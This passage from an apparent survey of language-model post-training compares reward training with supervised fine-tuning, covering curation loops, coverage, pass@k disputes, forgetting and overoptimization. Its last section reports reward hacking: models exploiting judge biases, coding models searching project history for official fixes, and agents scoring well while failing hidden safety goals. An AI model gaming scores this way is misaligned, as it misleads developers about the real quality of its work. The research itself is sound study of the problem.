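Selection and retraining can form a loop without anyone intending to optimize a reward. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures per request, users choose the one they like, and later models train on the chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a user sees $K$ samples and picks one with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the sample's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns to imitate the picks.

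They prove that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. As long as some samples score higher than others, the variance is positive and the average keeps rising. In the limit, the expected reward reaches its maximum and its variance vanishes. If the first model gives the highest-scoring responses any probability, the loop converges to the first model restricted to those responses. It never learns a response that the first model couldn't produce.

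When users choose among very many samples, each round of curation and retraining multiplies the model's distribution by $e^r$ and rescales it. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is proportional to $p_0\,e^{tr}$, where $p_0$ is the initial model's distribution. This is the optimum of RLHF with KL penalty weight $\beta=1/t$. Repeated curation is therefore a form of reward optimization, even though the developer only trains the model to imitate the chosen samples and never sees the reward.

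For the question about security updates, two such rounds lead to the same policy as the earlier single round with $\beta=0.5$, but with much smaller weights. The largest weight is 6.1 in the first round and 4.3 in the second, compared with 25.9 in the single round. As a result, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 7,000 unweighted ones in the first round and 5,400 in the second, but only 1,250 in the single round.

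Adding real data in every round limits how far the model drifts. Let each round mix $\lambda$ parts of curated samples with one part of real data. If $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, then after any number of rounds

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{real}})\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big),$$

provided the loop starts from the distribution of the real data. With four samples per choice and ten parts of real data to one part of curated data, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.36. The real data act much like the KL penalty in reward training, and the expected reward still rises above its initial level.

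Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce only aeroplanes. Rewarding the classifier's confidence in any class still made the mix of classes increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the training data contained two real images for every curated one, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

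### Losing coverage during training

A model can start with good coverage and lose it while its reward is rising. Suppose the assistant gives an excellent reply 17% of the time and a decent one 50% of the time. The rest of the time, it gives one of many different useless replies. The rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, so the average is 0.62. When the policy has one adjustable score per response, REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to

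$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. This comes to 0.065 for the excellent reply and 0.14 for the decent one. The decent reply gains more because it is already more common. After rescaling, the probability of the excellent reply actually falls slightly, although it has the highest reward.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case where this effect is severe. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response. In their example the base model needs at most six, so best-of-N would find one in a handful of attempts. REINFORCE, however, makes the optimal response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. The number of steps it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. This happens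 even with exact gradients, so collecting more samples per step wouldn't help.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement also lets the model lose the optimal response during training, and a strong one stops the model from improving much. The remedy is to keep the penalty strong but regularly replace the reference policy with the current model, so that each stage makes a small improvement that is easy to learn. If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ stages is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is $1/\beta$. With $\eta=1$, this is the formula Ferbach and colleagues derive for repeated curation.

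The reward after $t$ exact stages falls short of the maximum by at most $(\log C)/(\eta t)$, where $C$ is the average number of samples that the base model needs. The logarithm of $C$ is only 9.2 even when $C$ is 10,000, so poor coverage adds relatively few stages. But the bound on the total number of samples still grows in proportion to $C$. In the honesty example, too, most of the sampling fell in the first round. Huang and colleagues prove the complete guarantees only for a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, and it is unclear how often the collapse occurs in large networks.

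### Models with and without initial coverage

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the need for coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. For each of several models, they left one copy unmodified, used SFT to make a second produce a particular film quotation more often, and trained a third to avoid it. They then trained all the copies with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the complete quotation.

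| Model | Unmodified: before → after | SFT on the quotation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero after reward training. How often a model produced the quotation beforehand mattered more than its size, since the largest unmodified model learned nothing and a smaller one learned the quotation almost perfectly. Reproducing a quotation requires no reasoning, but a competition mathematics problem gave a similar result. Reward training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on the problem from 3.9% to 10.2%. For a copy that had already gone through SFT on the solution, the rate rose from 26.6% to 85.9%.

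A model may also have every skill a task requires and still never combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The test problems required two to four steps using both operations. Qu varied the SFT data and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after the reinforcement learning.

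| SFT data | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

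After learning the operations separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them learned nothing from the rewards, but Gemma did learn. According to the training logs, before reward training it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes may have been enough for it to start learning from the rewards. They also show that a model that solves no problems in a test set may still be able to solve some outside it.

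One hundred combined examples were enough for the other two models to sometimes sample a correct solution. Reward training then made them do so reliably, raising their accuracy about sevenfold.

### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers still disagree about whether reward training adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The trained versions solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at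 128 attempts. In effect, training had made the models less like model A in the earlier example and more like model B.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest arithmetic problems it solved and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this check covered only two problems. Unlike reward training, SFT on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every number of attempts, so new data extended what the model could solve.

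Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reward training. When allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all of them too. The paper also reports that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it attributes partly to a modest improvement in reasoning.

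The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks that the base model rarely solves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task. On 240 questions, the trained model used fewer solution methods per question than the base model (2.66 compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a method absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from such a sample 44% of the time.

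Qu describes two other replies to Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine those functions in ways they had not seen. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and improved their results whether the models had few attempts or many. When they applied SFT first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model.

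Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense reward training can only reweight what is already there. But if training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the developer gets a solution that no realistic amount of sampling could have found. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only the balance between existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems that a model solves in a fixed number of attempts. A rise or fall in pass@1024 therefore doesn't settle whether reward training can teach a model new strategies.

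### What partial credit and hints change

A response that is too rare to sample as a whole may consist of steps that are each fairly common. Suppose an honest reply about a refurbished phone requires the assistant to look up the phone's history and then report it accurately, and it does each independently 1% of the time. It then does both in about 1 of 10,000 samples, so if the judge rewards only the complete reply, training needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the judge also rewards looking up the history, about 300 samples are enough to find and reinforce that step, and another 300 are then enough for accurate reporting.

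Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this for a simplified language model. If rewards depend only on the final answer, the number of attempts needed to go beyond what the base model can already do may grow exponentially with the length of the response. If a judge checks each token as the model writes it, the number grows only in proportion to the length. For example, with ten options at each of 20 steps, guessing the whole sequence takes about $10^{20}$ attempts, while guessing one step at a time takes at most 200.

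Partial credit made a large difference in the experiments of Clay and colleagues. When the reward measured how closely the text resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation nearly 50% of the time, instead of 10%. On the mathematics problem, a judge that gave credit for five known steps of the solution raised the success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with almost no initial coverage. However, these two models started at 0.5% and 3.9%, and the model trained to avoid the correct answer never reached it, although it learned some of the steps. The judge also needed the steps of the solution, which the developer could instead have put into a demonstration.

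Without partial credit, a model may learn nothing from a hard problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses and compares each reward with the group's average, so if every response fails, all the differences are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this with a small amount of new data. They take 256 samples per problem to find problems that a model can barely solve or just fails to solve. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of these, and the weaker model trains on those solutions with SFT before reinforcement learning. They repeat the whole process three times.

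Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions add information from outside the model, so the gain doesn't show that rewards alone can extend what a model is able to solve.

A hint in the prompt, like the temporary instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used, can have a similar effect without any written solutions. If an instruction to be honest raises the assistant's chance of an honest reply about refurbished phones from one in 10,000 to one in ten, 29 samples give a 95% chance of at least one honest reply. The retailer's staff could also write a few honest replies themselves, which would probably cost less than sampling and judging 30,000 replies without the instruction.

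## Which works better in direct comparisons, and why?

In most published comparisons, reward training beats training on fixed data. In many of them, reward training also uses better-suited data, more data or more computing power, so the result alone doesn't show that optimizing a reward caused the improvement.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, judgments, optimizer and amount of computing power for both methods. Suppose the retailer trains one sales assistant on replies written by its staff and another with rewards, and the second is more honest. The reward may be the reason, but so may a better starting model or more training questions. Computing power is the hardest to match because reward training uses much of it to generate text. Researchers often match the number of updates or training examples instead.

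A common confound is which model writes the responses. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes training two models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. A stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions for SFT, while the models being trained wrote their own for reinforcement learning. Any difference in the results could therefore come from which model wrote the solutions instead of the training method.

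The two methods also learn from different problems, even when they start with the same list. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per group, 99% of groups are mixed if the model solves the problem half the time, but only about 8% are if it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, calls this an implicit data filter and proposes copying it by fine-tuning only on examples of medium difficulty.

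*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that some comparisons used SFT responses of uneven quality and many used small or early models. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it applied a new skill to other tasks.

### One set of comparisons, two procedures

Swamy and colleagues controlled for most of these differences. Their equivalence theorems predict that DPO and RLHF perform equally well when they use the same comparisons. The team tested this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

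Both procedures started from the same SFT model and used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. The offline procedure applied DPO to these comparisons. The online procedure fitted a reward model to them, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked the summaries with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both used the same optimizer and settings, so only the pairs of summaries differed.

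GPT-4o judged the finished models on 600 posts and preferred the online version. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the human data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A second pass of DPO over the fixed data didn't close the gap, but a round of sampling and ranking that started from the DPO-trained policy improved it further without new human judgments. The researchers also calculated the training objective directly and found that it had improved, so the gain wasn't only a result of GPT-4o's preferences.

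Both procedures took the same number of policy updates, but the online one used more computing power because it also had to train a reward model and generate about 2.3 million summaries.

The "online" method was also less online than its name suggests, because the researchers sampled all the summaries in one batch before the updates began. The policy therefore trained on a fixed dataset in both cases, and a developer could equally call the winning procedure data curation. The human comparisons covered summaries by various other policies, while the winning dataset consisted of the model's own summaries, selected by a learned judge.

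### Six explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues considered six possible reasons for the gap.

*New samples are valuable in themselves.* The paper offers no experiment to test this, only its informal argument that such samples add no information about what people prefer. That argument leaves open whether the samples make the existing information easier for a network to use.

Drift from the reference policy probably contributes to the gap in some settings. On fixed data, DPO controls the probabilities of the responses in the dataset and may let others drift. But both procedures used the same penalty here, and earlier studies found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

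One possible explanation is that extra examples make the optimization easier, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added posts from the SFT dataset and had the reward model label the new summaries. This nearly tripled the training data but hardly changed the win rate.

*Reward models make better use of varied data.* The researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which GPT-4o chose between two summaries from the SFT model. A round of sampling from the DPO-trained policy still improved that policy, but a round that started from the SFT model only matched DPO on the fixed pairs. Those pairs already consisted of the SFT model's own summaries, so ranking more of them with a learned judge gave no improvement. Much of the usual advantage may therefore come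 from training on the model's own responses.

*Reward models are better at scoring unfamiliar responses.* The researchers fitted three scoring functions to the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, a policy's log-probability, and DPO's score, which measures the policy against the reference. The reward model predicted held-out comparisons best and DPO's score predicted them worst. The order was the same when each function was used to pick the best of many new summaries. But the reward model was already ahead on the more familiar held-out comparisons, so unfamiliar responses can't be the root of its advantage.

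Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a model that judges responses well is simpler than one that writes them well, because none of their experiments gave clear evidence against it.

### Why a judge may be easier to learn than a policy

Suppose a judge scores the sales assistant's replies only by whether they mention that the warranty excludes water damage. A network could learn this rule from a modest number of comparisons. The policy has a harder task, since after every partial reply it has to know which next token leads to good complete replies. In the notation of Swamy and colleagues, with the entropy bonus from their theorems, the best policy chooses token $a$ after a partial reply $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

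$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(y)}.$$

Because the sum covers every way of finishing the reply, a simple $r$ can produce a complicated $Q$. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons means learning $Q$.

If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will tend to find a simple reward that explains the comparisons. Optimizing that reward then restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about what the networks can express, optimizing the learned reward produces the policy in this restricted set that best fits the comparisons.

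One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a larger one did no better. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging became as hard as writing, and tested that prediction in two ways.

The first experiment limited summaries to two words. If a response is a single token, no tokens remain to be generated after it, so $Q$ equals $r$ and the policy is no more complicated than the reward. Two-word summaries come close to this case. The online round improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

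The next experiment kept the usual length but changed the criterion to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written summary. Judging perfectly by this measure requires knowing that human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. The online round did not improve the score, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a policy can learn to rank responses without learning to write good ones. For example, a policy that multiplies the reference's odds of every correct response by 7.4 scores every correct response above every incorrect one when measured against the reference. But if the reference produces a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so only about seven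 times in a billion.

They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The policy-based score ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the policy never produced a correct route.

In their view, policy-based scores are worse in practice because they depend too much on exact wording. Raising one reply's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In their experiments, ordinary reward models were more accurate when responses were paraphrased or translated, but had no consistent advantage when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

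The two tests by Swamy and colleagues also fit this account, because two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording. The results on the narrow dataset are also hard to explain by simplicity alone, since a simpler judge should have helped in the round that started from the SFT model too. There is still good evidence that a separate reward model often learns more from the same comparisons than a policy does.

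Both accounts suggest that fixed data should be enough when responses are very short, such as when the sales assistant only has to answer "covered" or "not covered", or when the retailer wants the assistant to reproduce approved wording. Fixed data should also be enough if they are plentiful enough to determine the right reply in almost every case, but the steady gap suggests that 93,000 comparisons are far too few for summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be larger for long conversations and for agents that have to plan.

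For other tasks, these results favour using a learned judge, but not necessarily inside the training loop, since the winning procedure used the judge only to select a dataset.

### How often to collect new samples

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether one batch of samples is enough. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that generates responses. They did this at every step in online training, less often in semi-online training, and never in offline training, where the starting model generated all the responses. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a learned reward model chose the best and worst responses to ordinary user requests.

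The first three tests below measure accuracy in mathematics. In the last two, GPT-4 models judge the answers to general requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
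| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's gain on every test. This offline procedure closely resembles the one that Swamy and colleagues call online, because in both the starting model writes the responses, a judge selects pairs, and DPO trains the model on them. One round of curation therefore worked better than the original comparisons in Swamy and colleagues' study, but worse than continued sampling in the other.

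With continued sampling, the copy of the model that generates responses doesn't have to be updated at every step. In mathematics, updating it only every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9 on Math500, as good as fully online training. For general requests, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but every 5 or 10 steps worked well on most measures. A developer can therefore alternate between generating a large batch of responses and training on the selected ones, which is the repeated curation that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. The evidence comes from a single starting model, and the best interval depends on the task.

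### Does reward training generalize better?

Chu and colleagues popularized the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" in 2025. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that they compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and found that SFT struggled with problems unlike those in its training data. It also cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which reinforcement learning was 8 percentage points more accurate than SFT on unfamiliar data.

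Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether the data could explain such results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with eight samples per problem raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. The table shows the scores after SFT on different solutions to the same problems.

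| Author of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many solutions as in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained with reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from the trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough suitable solutions, SFT matched reinforcement learning. SFT scored 44.4 and reinforcement learning 43.8, but this difference is too small to show that SFT was better, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and each model was trained only once. On a second base model, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5.

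The number of different solutions mattered more than the amount of training. Training for several passes on fewer solutions, with about the same computing power, gave worse results. Larger datasets contained more examples of rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tests.

About 71% of the solutions in the largest datasets had wrong final answers. Adding these incorrect solutions to the correct ones still improved the results, possibly because many of their steps were sound. In this experiment, which model had written the solutions mattered more than whether they were correct.

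Reinforcement learning scored higher overall than training on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, but about 70% of the gap came from two tests, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options, the model trained on the Qwen3-14B solutions scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, probably because it gave answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize. On the other ten tests, reinforcement learning averaged 44.7 and this model averaged 41.7, a much smaller gap than in the overall scores.

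The study shows that a dataset can pass the benefit of reinforcement learning to another copy of the model. It doesn't show how to avoid reinforcement learning, because the best solutions came from a model already trained with it. A company could run reward training once and reuse the responses, much as Engels and Nanda suggested for passing on a teacher's behaviour.

### Why SFT makes models forget more

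Training a sales assistant to be honest about warranties shouldn't make it worse at arithmetic. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them considerably.

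The SFT data again came from other models, with DeepSeek R1 writing the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. Further experiments showed that the source of the data explains much of the difference. SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had.

They also compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on responses from the current model, one with GRPO and the other by imitating only the correct responses. The other two trained on fixed data, one with SFT and the other with a method that also makes wrong responses less likely. The two methods that used the current model's responses preserved old abilities better, and learning from wrong responses made little difference. Imitating selected responses therefore worked about as well as GRPO, as long as the current model kept generating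 them.

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation across methods and settings in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

A short calculation shows why a model's own responses keep this divergence small. Let $p$ be the starting policy and $S$ the set of acceptable responses. For any policy $q$ that gives only acceptable responses,

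$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ equals the starting policy restricted to $S$. Filtering a model's own responses therefore makes the smallest change that removes all the bad ones. (The divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the best predictor, but it predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.)

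If the sales assistant is honest 30% of the time, filtering its own replies gives a divergence of $-\log 0.3\approx1.2$. If it instead learns to copy honest replies from the retailer's staff, all written in a style it uses only 1% of the time, the divergence is at least $-\log 0.01\approx4.6$. Both methods make the assistant completely honest, but copying the staff changes it much more than honesty requires.

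SFT can even preserve more of a model's old abilities than reinforcement learning does. This happened in the image experiment when the researchers calculated which set of correct labels required the smallest change to the model and used those labels for SFT.

Sampling from the current model does not guarantee that it keeps its abilities either, since a strong reward on a narrow set of prompts can damage abilities the prompts don't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online on general requests alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on a mixture of general requests and mathematics instead raised the score to 57.3.

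### Improving SFT on fixed data

SFT can close some of the gap without new samples if it limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Zhu and colleagues' anchored method does this by adding a KL penalty to Dynamic Fine-Tuning. After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.5% on five mathematics tests with the anchored method, compared with 26.0% for Dynamic Fine-Tuning alone and 19.2% for ordinary SFT.

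Proximal SFT, developed by a different group of Zhu and colleagues, allows a direct comparison with reward training. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with either ordinary or proximal SFT, then trained each version further with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Mathematics, average of six tests | Other subjects, average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0 | 59.9 |
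| Ordinary SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Proximal SFT, then reinforcement learning | 53.3 | 64.1 |

On other subjects, proximal SFT alone did better than ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Most of its advantage over ordinary SFT came from a single instruction-following test. In mathematics, proximal SFT didn't replace reinforcement learning, which added another 6.3 points.

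The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that developers with good expert data generally use SFT first, possibly because it is simpler and more stable. In both the proximal experiment and Anthropic's experiment with constitutional documents, the model with better training before reinforcement learning was still ahead afterwards.

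## Does avoiding reward optimization stop a model from exploiting the judge's errors?

The judge will sometimes give a high score to a bad reply from the sales assistant, such as a friendly half-truth about water damage. Optimizing a policy for the judge's scores improves its replies at first, because most high-scoring replies are good. With further optimization, the policy produces more of the replies that the judge overrates, so the true quality of its replies levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Reward hacking is a broader term for raising any score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

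### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores defined true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

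They used two methods, Best-of-N and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold scores, measured from the starting level, fit these curves:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy, and $\beta$ here is not the penalty weight. By these formulas, the gain from Best-of-N disappears at four times the KL divergence where it peaked, and the gain from reinforcement learning disappears at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $N=60{,}000$.

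Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than Best-of-N did for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

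### Exploits in current models

Current reward models make errors that a policy could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit the judge. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

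Judges that score answers against a written list of criteria have similar problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges with known biases, including one towards answers that praise themselves. After some point in training, the judge's score kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. This point came much earlier in some runs than in others. Some of the affected models hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general test scored by a language model, possibly because that judge rewarded the same tricks.

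Models also exploit scores that don't come from a learned judge. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models hard problems from software projects, in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to look up the answers, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui attributes this behavior to earlier reinforcement learning in environments that did leak answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The review cautions that the comparison covers one model family and that different kinds of reward hacking shouldn't be combined into a single rate.

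Leaving out reward training on a particular task doesn't stop a model from exploiting the judge's errors on that task. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models with no training on a set of tasks earned high visible rewards on them while doing badly on hidden safety goals. But developers have usually trained such models with rewards on other tasks, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone would produce the same behaviour.

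### Selecting data with the same score

Best-of-N only selects responses, but the true quality of those it selects still rises and then falls as N grows. Rejection sampling applies SFT to the selected responses, so it teaches the model the judge's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and other methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons.

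Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They compared Best-of-N with weighting fixed responses exponentially, using the same weights that make imitation match reward training. For both methods, the highest gold score achievable using a proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

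Their theory explains why more comparisons help so slowly. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the average true reward can then rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $pM$ is 1,000, the comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons raise this to 5.4. The limit applies to any use of the comparisons, with or without a reward model, so turning them into data weights can't get around it.

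A simple example shows how a filter can be too strict. Suppose a judge ranks all honest replies about the warranty above all lies, except that it gives the highest score to any reply containing the phrase "to be completely transparent", honest or not. One reply in 10,000 contains the phrase, and 30% of those replies are honest, the same share as in the rest of the recordings.

| Replies kept | Share with the phrase | Share that are honest |
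|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 30% |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 99.3% |
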